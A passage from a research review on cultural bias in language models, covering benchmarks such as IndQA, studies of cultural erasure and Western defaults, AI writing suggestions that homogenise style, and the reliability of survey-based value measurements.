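
It isn't clear how much of the change in rankings is due to culture. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics supply a third of the annotated sample but only 2.9% of the sensitive questions, so a model that is strong in science will drop in the sensitive ranking whatever it knows about other societies. The mix of subjects also explains the odd result that models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones. In a smaller version of the exam, with 200 questions of each kind per language, models scored lower on the sensitive questions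 than on the agnostic ones, and their scores on the sensitive questions varied more between languages.

Singh and colleagues used only the original questions. A model that does well in Swahili on the questions labeled sensitive has therefore mostly shown that it can discuss the United States in Swahili. The labels help show how little a translated exam reveals about a model's knowledge of Tanzania.

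### Questions written in India

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes one of the larger attempts to test what models know about a country. For this benchmark, 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use in conversation. The questions cover ten areas, including food, law and ethics, literature, religion and everyday life. The experts included a Tamil poet, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha.

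Models answer in free text. For each question, an expert listed what a good answer should include or avoid and gave each item points according to its importance. Another language model checks which items an answer satisfies, and the answer's score is the share of available points it earns. If mentioning a ritual's regional name is worth 3 points out of 10 and an answer omits it, that answer can score at most 70%.

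Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, lists the scores from the November 2025 launch. The last column shows which models OpenAI used to select the questions.

| Model | IndQA score | Used to select questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking High) | 34.9% | Partly |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7% | No |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | No |
| OpenAI o3 (High) | 28.1% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | Yes |
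| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% | No |

OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so GPT-5's score of 35% doesn't mean it can answer only about a third of what an educated Indian could. If a model can answer 90 of 100 draft questions and the organisers discard most of those 90, its score on the remainder will be low. OpenAI says this selection may also put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors. It also warns against comparing scores across languages, since each language has different questions. The benchmark is better suited to tracking progress, and scores rose sharply from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5. All of these models are at least a year old, so current ones may do considerably better.

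A model's fluency in a language is a poor guide to its cultural knowledge. GPT-5 scored 91 on the Hindi reasoning index in Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language*, close to the 94 of the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The way OpenAI selected its questions explains some of the gap between that 91 and GPT-5's 35 on OpenAI's test, but probably not all of it. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) reports a similar gap for a smaller model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 80.6% on a multilingual version of MMLU and 10% on Indian cultural knowledge. However, the cultural scores of all five models in that study are multiples of ten, so the test may have had as few as ten questions.

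### How models lose rare facts

A model can get a regional festival wrong even though its training data may well include text about it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews several reasons for this.

One reason models get less documented cultures wrong is that facts about them appear less often in the pretraining data. Each time a fact appears, training adjusts the model's parameters slightly towards it, so the expected adjustment is proportional to the fact's frequency. If one festival appears in one document in 10,000 and another in one document in 10 million, the model trains on the first a thousand times as often. Between appearances of the second, training makes many unrelated adjustments, which can overwrite what the model learned about it.

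The training objective also rewards a safe guess. A model that can't recall what people eat at the rarer festival will usually lower its penalty by predicting something common to many festivals, such as sweets. The answer is fluent but generic or false, and it shows no sign of doubt.

Even a fact that the model has retained may never reach the user. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before choosing the next one. In nucleus sampling, the software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a set total, say 90%. Suppose three common words have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 12%, and the correct local word has 3%. The first three add up to 92%, so the software drops the correct word, and its chance of appearing falls from 3% to zero.

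Post-training can worsen the problem by teaching a model to hedge on obscure questions. But Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that larger models forget fewer rare facts, which is consistent with the improvement on IndQA.

### Omission and simplification

A description of a place can be accurate in every sentence and still give readers a poor idea of it. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "erasure" from media studies, where scholars have used it to describe how newspapers and television treat some communities. Erasure by omission means that a culture doesn't appear at all, while erasure by simplification means that it appears only in a shallow, one-sided form.

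The researchers looked for simplification by having a pretrained model describe 50 cities. They took ten samples from each of five prompts per city, for a total of 2,500 descriptions. Three raters marked the themes in each description, such as culture, the economy, history or political unrest. Eight of the ten cities with the most cultural content were in the West, while nine of the ten with the least were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities with the most economic content were in Africa or Asia. One description introduces Mogadishu as the capital of Somalia and moves straight on to the civil war, whereas a description of Santiago covers its cathedral, main square and the view from a hill.

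The contrast is a matter of degree. Raters found culture in 21.4% of the descriptions of African cities and economic matters in 20.0%, so culture came up slightly more often even there. The African descriptions stand out only when compared with those of other continents. The model was also unreliable about well-documented places. For example, its output included the false claim that Tokyo's Narita airport was named after a prime minister. The airport is named after a nearby city.

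Qadri and colleagues tested for omission in travel advice by collecting 280 answers to prompts of the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?", covering seven interests. Cities in Southern Europe appeared in 48.9% of the answers, Western Europe in 41.1% and Eastern Asia in 40.7%. No answer named a city in Western, Eastern or Central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or most of the Pacific. Someone who asked about music or architecture would not have been told about Lagos, Zanzibar or Samarkand. London was the only Northern European city named, so omission also affects Europeans outside the capitals.

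The model included Southern Asia but simplified it. The region appeared mostly in answers about spirituality, and 68% of its mentions were of Varanasi, a Hindu holy city.

It is hard to say what the right frequencies are. A guidebook editor naming two or three cities for an art lover might well choose Paris and Florence every time. Qadri and colleagues point out that London and Paris each hold less than a tenth of their region's population, but population is an odd standard for museums. Comparing the model's answers with visitor numbers or with recommendations by well-travelled people would show how far it exaggerates existing habits. Still, the absence of three African regions from all 280 answers on seven subjects is striking.

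### Western answers to Arabic prompts

An earlier paper, *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), tested whether models adapt when the language and the situation both point to a particular culture. The researchers collected Arabic posts from Twitter, removed a name, dish, drink or similar item from each, and had models fill the gap. Of the 628 prompts, 250 contained an explicit Arab reference and 378 were neutral. The researchers also compiled 20,368 items and classed them as Arab or Western. All 16 models had been trained on Arabic, some only on Arabic.

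Even with an explicit Arab reference, the models strongly favored Western items. In the example that gave the paper its title, the Arabic text mentions Islamic prayer and then going for a drink. Arabic speakers would normally take that to mean coffee or tea, but the models suggested alcohol.

The models also used the word "poor" more often in stories about characters with Arab names, and "wealthy" more often in stories about those with Western names. Many Arab characters were born into "a poor and modest family". When picking out names in a text, the models recognised Western places better than Arab ones, by up to 20 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly all of them were also more likely to misread a sentence as negative when it contained an Arab item.

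The study helps explain why models trained only on Arabic had the same problem. Naous and colleagues searched Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, for places with an Arabic label and found about 9,500 in North America, 1,500 in Europe and 1,000 in the Arab world. Arabic text is often about places outside the Arab world, and the researchers conclude that Wikipedia may not be the best source for a model meant to understand Arab culture.

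The newest general models in this study were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tripled the test's coverage and added English translations of every prompt and item, so researchers can check whether the same model treats Arab items differently in Arabic and English. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to Asian languages.

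### Writing with an American autocomplete

All the studies above examined what models produce. Measuring the effects on users requires experiments with people, and there are few of these. The most detailed is *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), which was presented at a conference in 2025.

The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in their country since birth. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to see suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey as they typed and could be accepted with a key. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without suggestions.

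The researchers used software to turn each text into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning and style, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations, which means that a random pair of texts written with suggestions would be more similar than a random pair written without them about 62% of the time.

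In a second test, a simple classifier guessed the writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided texts to 83.5% on those written with suggestions. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, hardly better than the 55% it would have scored by always answering "Indian". The emails contain no dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, so the suggestions must have changed the phrasing as well. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

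These results could also mean that everyone was drifting towards GPT-4o's style. Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with suggestions in one country with unaided texts from the other to find out who moved towards whom. The suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small. Suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', which could explain some of the difference. The statistical tests treat almost 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than the published significance levels imply. The experiment is stronger evidence that the two groups' writing converged than that it became more American.

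Individual texts show the loss more clearly. A participant writing about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, without suggestions mentioned earthen lamps and the worship of cows and the goddess Laxmi. One who had suggestions wrote about family gatherings, new clothes, gifts and "happiness and warmth". An unaided text on biryani included details such as the Malabar style, nutmeg and a date chutney, while an assisted one had praise for "rich flavors and spices". The assisted texts contain nothing false, but they resemble the generic answers a model gives when it has learned little about a subject, even though these writers knew the subject well.

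The suggestions had much less influence on what people chose to write about. The model's first suggestion for a favourite festival was always Christmas, but only 5 of the 36 Indians with suggestions wrote about it, compared with 3 of the 24 without. Its first suggestion for food was always pizza or sushi, and sushi appeared in three assisted Indian texts and no unaided ones. Indian public figures were the subject of 54% of unaided Indian texts and 44% of assisted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

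Agarwal and colleagues also found that suggestions cut average writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that was not significant. Indians gained less speed per accepted suggestion, so they had to accept more of them to get the same benefit. The paper's claim that Americans gained more efficiency is true only in this per-suggestion sense.

About 85% of the Indian participants had a university degree, and all of them worked on a Western platform, so they were probably more used to American English than most Indians are. The experiment ended with the fourth text, so it can't show whether people keep writing more generically once the suggestions are gone. In a later study, 115 Indian writers used regional models, which gives some evidence on whether local training helps.

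### Creative work with a matching model

A cultural mismatch could also make a model less useful, whether or not it changes the user's style. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the American ChatGPT with the Chinese ErnieBot in *AI models as cultural beings*. They first gave versions 3.5 and 4 of each model a set of psychological questionnaires, and found that the answers largely reflected the norms and ways of thinking of the models' home countries. This contrasts with the survey comparisons in which Chinese models were no closer to Chinese opinion than American ones were, but this study used different questionnaires and older models.

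In an experiment, people worked on creative problems with a model that either matched or did not match their cultural background. With a matching model, their solutions to local problems were more useful but no more novel. On global problems, matching made no difference to usefulness. A field study based on reports from employees and their supervisors found the same pattern.

Tan and colleagues attribute the benefit to flow, a state of absorption in a task, which was stronger when user and model matched. But flow should help with global problems too, and the benefit was limited to local ones. A simpler explanation may be that a Chinese model has more information about China and so makes more practical suggestions there. If so, developers could provide the same benefit by improving a model's local knowledge, without changing its values.

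The field study makes it more likely that the effect exists outside the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because employees who use a model from their own culture may differ from their colleagues in other ways that affect their work.

### What people in Latin America expect from health chatbots

A cultural mismatch in health advice could do serious damage, but the evidence is mostly what people say they need. For *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) held eight workshops in Peru, in Argentina and with Latin American migrants in London and Cardiff. Half were for health and computing professionals and half for members of the public. Participants told stories about conversations on health and about obstacles to getting care. The organisers brought up chatbots only afterwards, so that participants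 were free to conclude that no technology was needed.

The main finding is that participants did not separate culture from money, politics, geography and local logistics. In Peru, for example, people may rely on a *posta* (a small health centre with limited primary care), door-to-door volunteers or a traditional healer. Rural communities often depend on whatever food is available in the region. If a chatbot told someone in the Andes to see a specialist this week and eat more fish, the advice might be medically correct but useless. A chatbot could make this mistake without favouring Western values, and a values survey would not detect it.

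Peters and colleagues doubt that more data alone will solve the problem. The available text about a community often comes from outsiders, so a model trained on it may learn how they see the community. They call instead for systems that better accommodate different ways of understanding health and take more account of relationships, since health decisions often involve more people than the patient.

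Workshops like these are good at finding problems that researchers would not have thought of, but they can't establish how often the problems occur or whether anyone has come to harm. Peters and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to health questions were significantly worse in Chinese and Hindi than in English. But that study assessed only the answers, not whether people acted on them and were harmed as a result.

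### Harms that remain predictions

The broadest claims concern long-term effects on whole cultures. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) argue that human success depends on many groups learning from one another, and that very large models act like a single mind that homogenises and erases bodies of cultural knowledge. They illustrate the dangers with short stories about individual users. In one, an 11-year-old Romanian boy asks an AI system for male role models, and it recommends the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. In another, a developer takes a teaching tool to Indian villages, where it fails because its designers had judged it by how well it rewarded individual achievement. These stories show how harm could occur, but they are not evidence that it has.

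Qadri and colleagues warn that distorted portrayals could reinforce digital inequality and affect how people treat the groups portrayed, but they didn't test these social effects either. Their argument rests on the history of other media, including colonial powers' use of one-sided stories about Africa. Their own tests examined only text and involved no readers, so they can't show whether someone who reads about Mogadishu's civil war thinks less of Somalis, or whether a tourist who gets the usual list of cities would otherwise have gone to Dakar.

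The writing experiment offers some support for the prediction of cultural loss. If suggestions make many people's texts slightly more alike, and developers train later models on those texts, each generation's training data will contain fewer of the details that unaided writers include. A detail such as the worship of cows at Diwali could then become rarer online than in Indian homes, and models would be even less likely to mention it.

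Other results from the same experiment count against the more alarming versions of this claim. Participants mostly ignored the foods and festivals the model suggested, and accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw. American texts became more similar to one another by about as much as Indian texts did, so some of the lost variety isn't caused by a culture being poorly documented. People also learn about their own festivals from relatives and neighbours, and a writing assistant doesn't replace them.

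It is still unclear whether small changes in a single session add up over the years. To find out, researchers would have to follow writers for months, compare them with people who don't use suggestions, and occasionally switch the suggestions off to see whether the local details come back.

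## Can these measurements be trusted?

A model's cultural score can change when the researcher reverses the answer options or rewords the instructions, and most published tests don't show by how much. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 instruments for measuring language models' values. Only three came with a statistic on whether repeating the measurement would give a similar result. Studies that have made such checks mostly support the finding that models lean towards Western values, but not the exact position of any one model.

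### Three assumptions behind a cultural score

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (March 2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell identified three assumptions that survey-based tests tend to rely on. Stability means the score describes the model and would stay much the same if someone asked the same thing slightly differently. Extrapolability means a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will also agree with it on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make a model take on a particular culture's views. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and concluded that none of the assumptions holds in general.

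To test stability, they took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered on four-point scales. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option, neither of which changes the meaning of the question. After they converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model that moved one step in the same direction on a third of the questions would shift by about 0.114 on average. That could be enough to change which country the model appears to resemble.

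The researchers also tested stability without asking about values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs of opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then judged the letters, while the researchers varied four things:

- whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately;
- whether it had to give reasons first;
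- whether the scale had four, five or six points;
- whether it was playing a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

Across six dimensions, that makes 24 comparisons, and the ratings changed statistically significantly in 14 of them. Asking for reasons had the largest effects. The number of points on the scale had a slight effect on five of the six dimensions. Some of these changes are less trivial than Khan and colleagues suggest. A career coach might reasonably like a tone that a hiring manager would mark down, and a model that has to give reasons is doing a somewhat different task.

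A test of extrapolability used Hofstede's questionnaire and data on 65 countries. Software grouped the countries using all six of the questionnaire's dimensions, and then again using every smaller selection of them. With only a few dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping hardly better than random groups would. This was true both for answers from models imitating each country and for the human data, so the problem isn't specific to language models. Two countries with similar attitudes to hierarchy may disagree about almost everything else. A test on a few topics therefore can't support a claim that a model is "aligned with Japan", however stable the score is.

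The steerability test measured how closely models matched the survey results when told to answer as people from the 15 countries. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Prompts that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94, which means that another country's survey results would still have been a better guide to a country's answers than a model's imitation.

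The first ratio, 6.14, is suspiciously high. If countries typically differ by about 0.114 on a question, a model that picked options at random would have a ratio of roughly 3, so the models may have misunderstood the scale. The format probably also inflates both ratios, because a model gave one option per question, while a country's result averages many people and so tends to be nearer the middle.

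Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between pairs of outcomes and reported that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar hierarchy with a four-point scale that had no neutral option, but when they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This shows that the hierarchy depended on forcing a choice. The model could still be biased, since it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer. Khan and colleagues don't consider cultural evaluation fundamentally invalid, and say that the assumptions may hold in particular circumstances.

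### Which results survive a change of format

Later studies have found mixed effects from changing the order of answer options. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reversing the options on multiple-choice questions changed the average score by only 0.03, and the models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. But in *Whose Norms?* (2026), whether the answer that fitted a culture's norms came first or second noticeably changed how often several models chose it, so researchers can't assume that a new model is unaffected by order.

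In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including GPT-6.1 sol and Claude Opus 5. The models judged up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. Some replies were free sentences, while others had to begin with "yes" or "no" or consist of a single letter. In nearly all formats, the pattern of judgements across the stories stayed much the same, with typical correlations of at least 0.90.

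The exception was negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" In Japanese, "yes" to a neutral negative question confirms the negative, whereas an English speaker may use "yes" or "no" to express the same opinion. Huang and colleagues interpreted each reply first by its opening word and then by the whole sentence. The two interpretations conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Counting only the opening word would have shown moral differences between languages where the full sentences showed none.

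The high correlations make the measurements look a little more reliable than they are. All the models condemn the obvious wrongs and accept the harmless acts, so even two different models answering in the same language had an average correlation of 0.81. Answers may be less stable on questions that divide whole societies, such as whether children must care for their parents, because those questions lack this shared pattern.

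Models also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Many questionnaires include opposed statements to catch this habit in people. For example, someone who agrees that children must look after their parents should disagree that parents have no claim on their children. Didenko and colleagues describe a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. People's scores on opposed sets of statements had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. The models' correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that agreed with one set usually agreed with its opposite as well. If all the statements in a questionnaire favor the same value, a model with this habit will appear to hold that value strongly and consistently.

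How researchers get answers from a model can affect the results even more than how they word the questions. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small models 143 items from the World Values Survey and measured the mean squared difference between their answers and human averages. The same measure between countries ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from the United States when Libovický sampled its answers repeatedly, but 0.188 when he always took the most likely next token. The choice of method therefore determined whether the model appeared about as close to Americans as another Western country is, or much further from them than Germany is from Iran.

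A model can match a population's average answers without reproducing how those answers are related, and even the set-up that gave 0.022 had this fault. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlations between all pairs of questions and compared the resulting patterns. The largest distance between any two of the human populations was 0.95, but this Mistral set-up was 1.62 from the American pattern, and its answers were more strongly correlated than people's are. This comparison treats repeated runs of one model as if they were different people, which is debatable, but researchers who use models to simulate surveys make the same assumption.

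Choices in concrete situations may be steadier than questionnaire answers. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% across five wordings of the instructions, while decisions about everyday dilemmas varied by only 2.5%.

Didenko and colleagues built their own test from 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options, and gave it to 20 models. The models' answers depended heavily on the role they played. On average, they chose the more secular or freedom-minded option 57% of the time when acting as someone's agent, and 80% of the time when judging another person's behaviour. The ranking of the models was more stable. It agreed more than chance would predict across roles, topics, two languages and two temperature settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second on both value axes in every role, but some models in the middle moved by nine places or more. T-Lite went from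 19th to 4th on one axis when the role changed.

The order of the answer options could skew that ranking. Among the 141 items for which Didenko and colleagues could automatically identify the secular or freedom-minded option, that option came second in 129, and they kept the order fixed. A model that tends to pick the second option would seem more secular and freedom-minded than it is. Huang and colleagues found a preference of this kind in their models, though a small one on average. Didenko and colleagues also did not give the scenarios to any people, so their test can compare models with each other but not with a population.

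### Noise and signal on the cultural map

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (August 2026), An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad measured how much of a model's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map is noise. They put the map's ten questions to 12 models in English, under 30 versions of the instructions. These combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", with a neutral, a friendly or a combative tone. They also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices a model makes when it generates text. For each model and question, they then calculated

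noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers across seeds, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 wordings, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers.

Suppose a model rates the importance of God from 1 to 10. Its answers vary by 0.6 across seeds and 0.9 across wordings, while average ratings usually differ by 1.2 between models. The noise is then (0.6 + 0.9) / 1.2 = 1.25 times the usual difference between models, so asking once can't reliably show that this model is more religious than another.

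Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had no ratio because the model refused too often. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the other 117 (42%) and exceeded 2 in 14. More capable models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for GPT-4o mini.

These figures are somewhat too high because Nguyen and Ahmad add the standard deviations of the two sources of noise. When the sources are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. In the example, that is √(0.6² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.08, and the ratio falls to 0.90. Nguyen and Ahmad call their sum a conservative upper bound, but overestimating the noise makes the threshold easier to cross. Applying the square-root formula to their published values leaves about 37 combinations (32%) above 1. For GPT-4o, the comparison of wordings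 already included some random variation, which the sum counts twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures are instead too low, because its set-up allowed no variation between seeds.

σ_culture measures the spread between models and, despite its name, contains no data from any country. The ratio therefore tests whether researchers can tell models apart, not whether a model's distance from a population is real. Suppose all 12 models rate the importance of God at about 3, with averages that differ by 0.2, and each has noise of 0.4. The ratio is 2, which fails the test. But if people in some country average 9, every model is about 6 points away from them, 15 times the noise. To judge that gap, researchers would have to divide the noise by the gap instead of by σ_culture.

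A low ratio can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of 0.57 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, well below 1, but its answers to 25 of the 29 other wordings differed from its answer to the first. The ratio was low because the models disagreed so widely on this question that Claude's own changes were small by comparison.

Changing the tone alone also moved models on the map. Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.41 units, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. Tao and colleagues put GPT-4o 4.10 units from Jordan, so a change of tone could move a model more than half that distance. A claim that a model is "closest to Finland" therefore means little without a range of uncertainty.

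### Does the lean come from the test or from the training?

The general direction of the models' lean holds despite these problems. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of the 12 models on the map, and under neutral instructions all ten fell in its self-expressive half. Mistral-7B was 3.66 units into that half, so it would have stayed there even if the whole 2.41-unit shift had been towards survival values.

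Nguyen and Ahmad argue that this shared position reflects the survey, as applied to models, more than the training data. They reason that if the training data were responsible, a model trained for Arabic should move towards Arab countries, but AceGPT didn't. The Chinese Qwen models likewise stayed in the self-expressive half.

AceGPT is weak evidence that Arabic training leaves a model's values unchanged, because the test could not place it and the questions were in English, not Arabic. The model gave no usable answer about national pride under any of the 30 wordings, and it answered the question about God under only four and the one about happiness under six. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the missing answer on national pride with a neutral value, AceGPT landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, but they don't endorse that position. Its answers on abortion had a ratio of 5.56,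 the highest in the study.

The refusals expose a problem with the map, because the questions that separate societies most clearly are also ones that developers are likely to train models to avoid. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused to rate homosexuality and abortion under every wording. AceGPT's refusals were inconsistent, since it answered the question on national pride in five of ten runs at a higher temperature.

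There is strong evidence that training data affect models' answers. In controlled experiments by Liu and colleagues, the answers followed the mixture of opinions in the training data. That pattern could not have appeared if the questionnaire produced the same result for every model.

The lean also appears when models answer everyday requests instead of a questionnaire. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 21 models reply freely to requests such as help with writing or travel. A reply to someone grieving, for example, might offer the comfort of faith or a secular reminder that healing takes time. GPT-4o judged which values each reply expressed. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between replies to the same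 requests, and only 41% of the people's scores were within the models' range.

The same study offers some support for the other explanation. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi. Testing only in English may therefore overstate the lean that many users would see. GPT-4o is not an ideal judge because it has the same lean, although its labels matched the researchers' on 80% to 91% of sample replies.

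Poor translation could also produce differences between languages, but one test suggests that it isn't the main cause. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models answered official and machine-translated versions of a 62-item political questionnaire. In Spanish and French, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 for nearly every model. Machine translation is much less reliable in languages with little online text, so this result may not hold for Quechua or Yoruba.

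The evidence suggests that training gives models a real lean, while a test's wording, format and language affect how large the lean appears. Nguyen and Ahmad are right that a model's position on the map doesn't directly measure its training data, but the data may still have influenced that position considerably.

### Scores that measure something else

A score can also be perfectly repeatable without measuring what its name suggests. On NormAd, the test with short stories about etiquette, models scored low when they were given only the country. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this failure comes from the "neutral" label rather than from unfamiliarity with local customs. The label marks stories that have nothing to do with a particular rule. A prompt that gives only the country leaves out that rule, so the model has no way to determine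 that the rule is irrelevant.

Neutral stories make up 30.5% of the corrected dataset, so a model that never recognises one can score at most 69.5%. Given only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised no neutral stories and scored 65.3%, so it judged about 94% of the other stories correctly. A buyer who saw only the 65.3% would badly underestimate how well the model applies local etiquette.

Other tests make models look better than they are. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) examined 89,253 texts that 12 models had written about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. In the stories and news reports, a language model picked out cultural details, such as apple pie, croissants or the Latin Quarter in Paris, and rated how relevant each was to the three cultural settings. On average, the details were rated most relevant to the setting associated with the language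 of the request. An evaluator could easily take this as a sign that models adapt to their readers' culture.

Feng and colleagues then checked how much of this impression came from names and wording. They trained a classifier to guess the original language from a single detail, and its accuracy fell as they removed clues:

| Version of the detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 99.1% |
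| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names replaced by a common token | 55.8% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |

With place names removed, about two thirds of the accuracy above chance disappeared. Apart from the names, a story about Monsieur Léon in Paris may be the same one the model would tell about Mr Brown in New York. However, accuracy remained well above chance, and a place name can carry real cultural content, so removing it takes away more than a superficial clue.

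The study has measurement problems. Only 6.6% of the stories and reports contained a cultural detail that met the researchers' criteria. Human raters agreed only moderately with the automatic relevance scores, with 64% of their ratings falling within two points on a seven-point scale. The study covered three languages with abundant text and did not test whether a reader in Lyon or Chengdu would find the stories convincing.

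### Checks for a credible score

These studies suggest checks that a developer should make before publishing a cultural score or using one in a release decision.

- Ask each question in several wordings and with the options in both orders, and report the spread of results with the average. If money is short, swapping the order is a better use of it than repeating an identical prompt, according to research that Didenko and colleagues review.
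- Sample the answers repeatedly, at the settings that users will have. Libovický recommends dozens of samples per question and more than one measure of distance.
- Include statements that point in opposite directions, and offer a neutral option in at least one version.
- Keep the survey's official wording. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" to avoid refusals by AceGPT, and that question became the noisiest of the ten. When they restored the original wording, its median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.
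- Report refusals for each question and model. Leaving them out, or counting them as a neutral answer, hides the questions on which a model is least usable.
- Compare the gap between the model and the population with the noise in the model's answers, and with the gaps between real countries.
- Read whole replies as well as opening words, and repeat the test in the languages that people will use. If the replies seem well adapted to a culture, check whether the impression survives translation and the removal of names.
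- Test some topics that played no part in choosing or adjusting the model, since agreement on one set of issues is a poor guide to the next.
- Publish the method before running the test, and invite others to look for a reasonable variation that overturns the result. Khan and colleagues recommend both.
- Give the same items to people from the population concerned. Repeating a test can show that a score is consistent, but only a comparison with people can show that it has anything to do with their values.

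## Do local languages, cultural prompts or regional training fix the problem?

Each of these remedies has helped in some test, but none reliably makes a model fit a population it fitted badly before. Naming a country in the prompt is easy and improves the fit for most countries, but worsens it for others. Writing in the local language changes the style of a model's answers, but doesn't necessarily bring their content closer to the opinions of people who speak it. Extra training can correct the answers for one group and make them worse for another. Most regional models that researchers have tested do no better than general ones.

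### Naming the country in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or group would. The prompt makes some continuations more likely but doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can bring out what the model has learned about a country but can't supply anything it never learned.

Tao and colleagues ran the widest test, using the ten questions of the cultural map. For each of 107 countries and territories, they told each model that it was an average human being born and living there. The distances below are averages over all 107.

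| Model | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named | Share of countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

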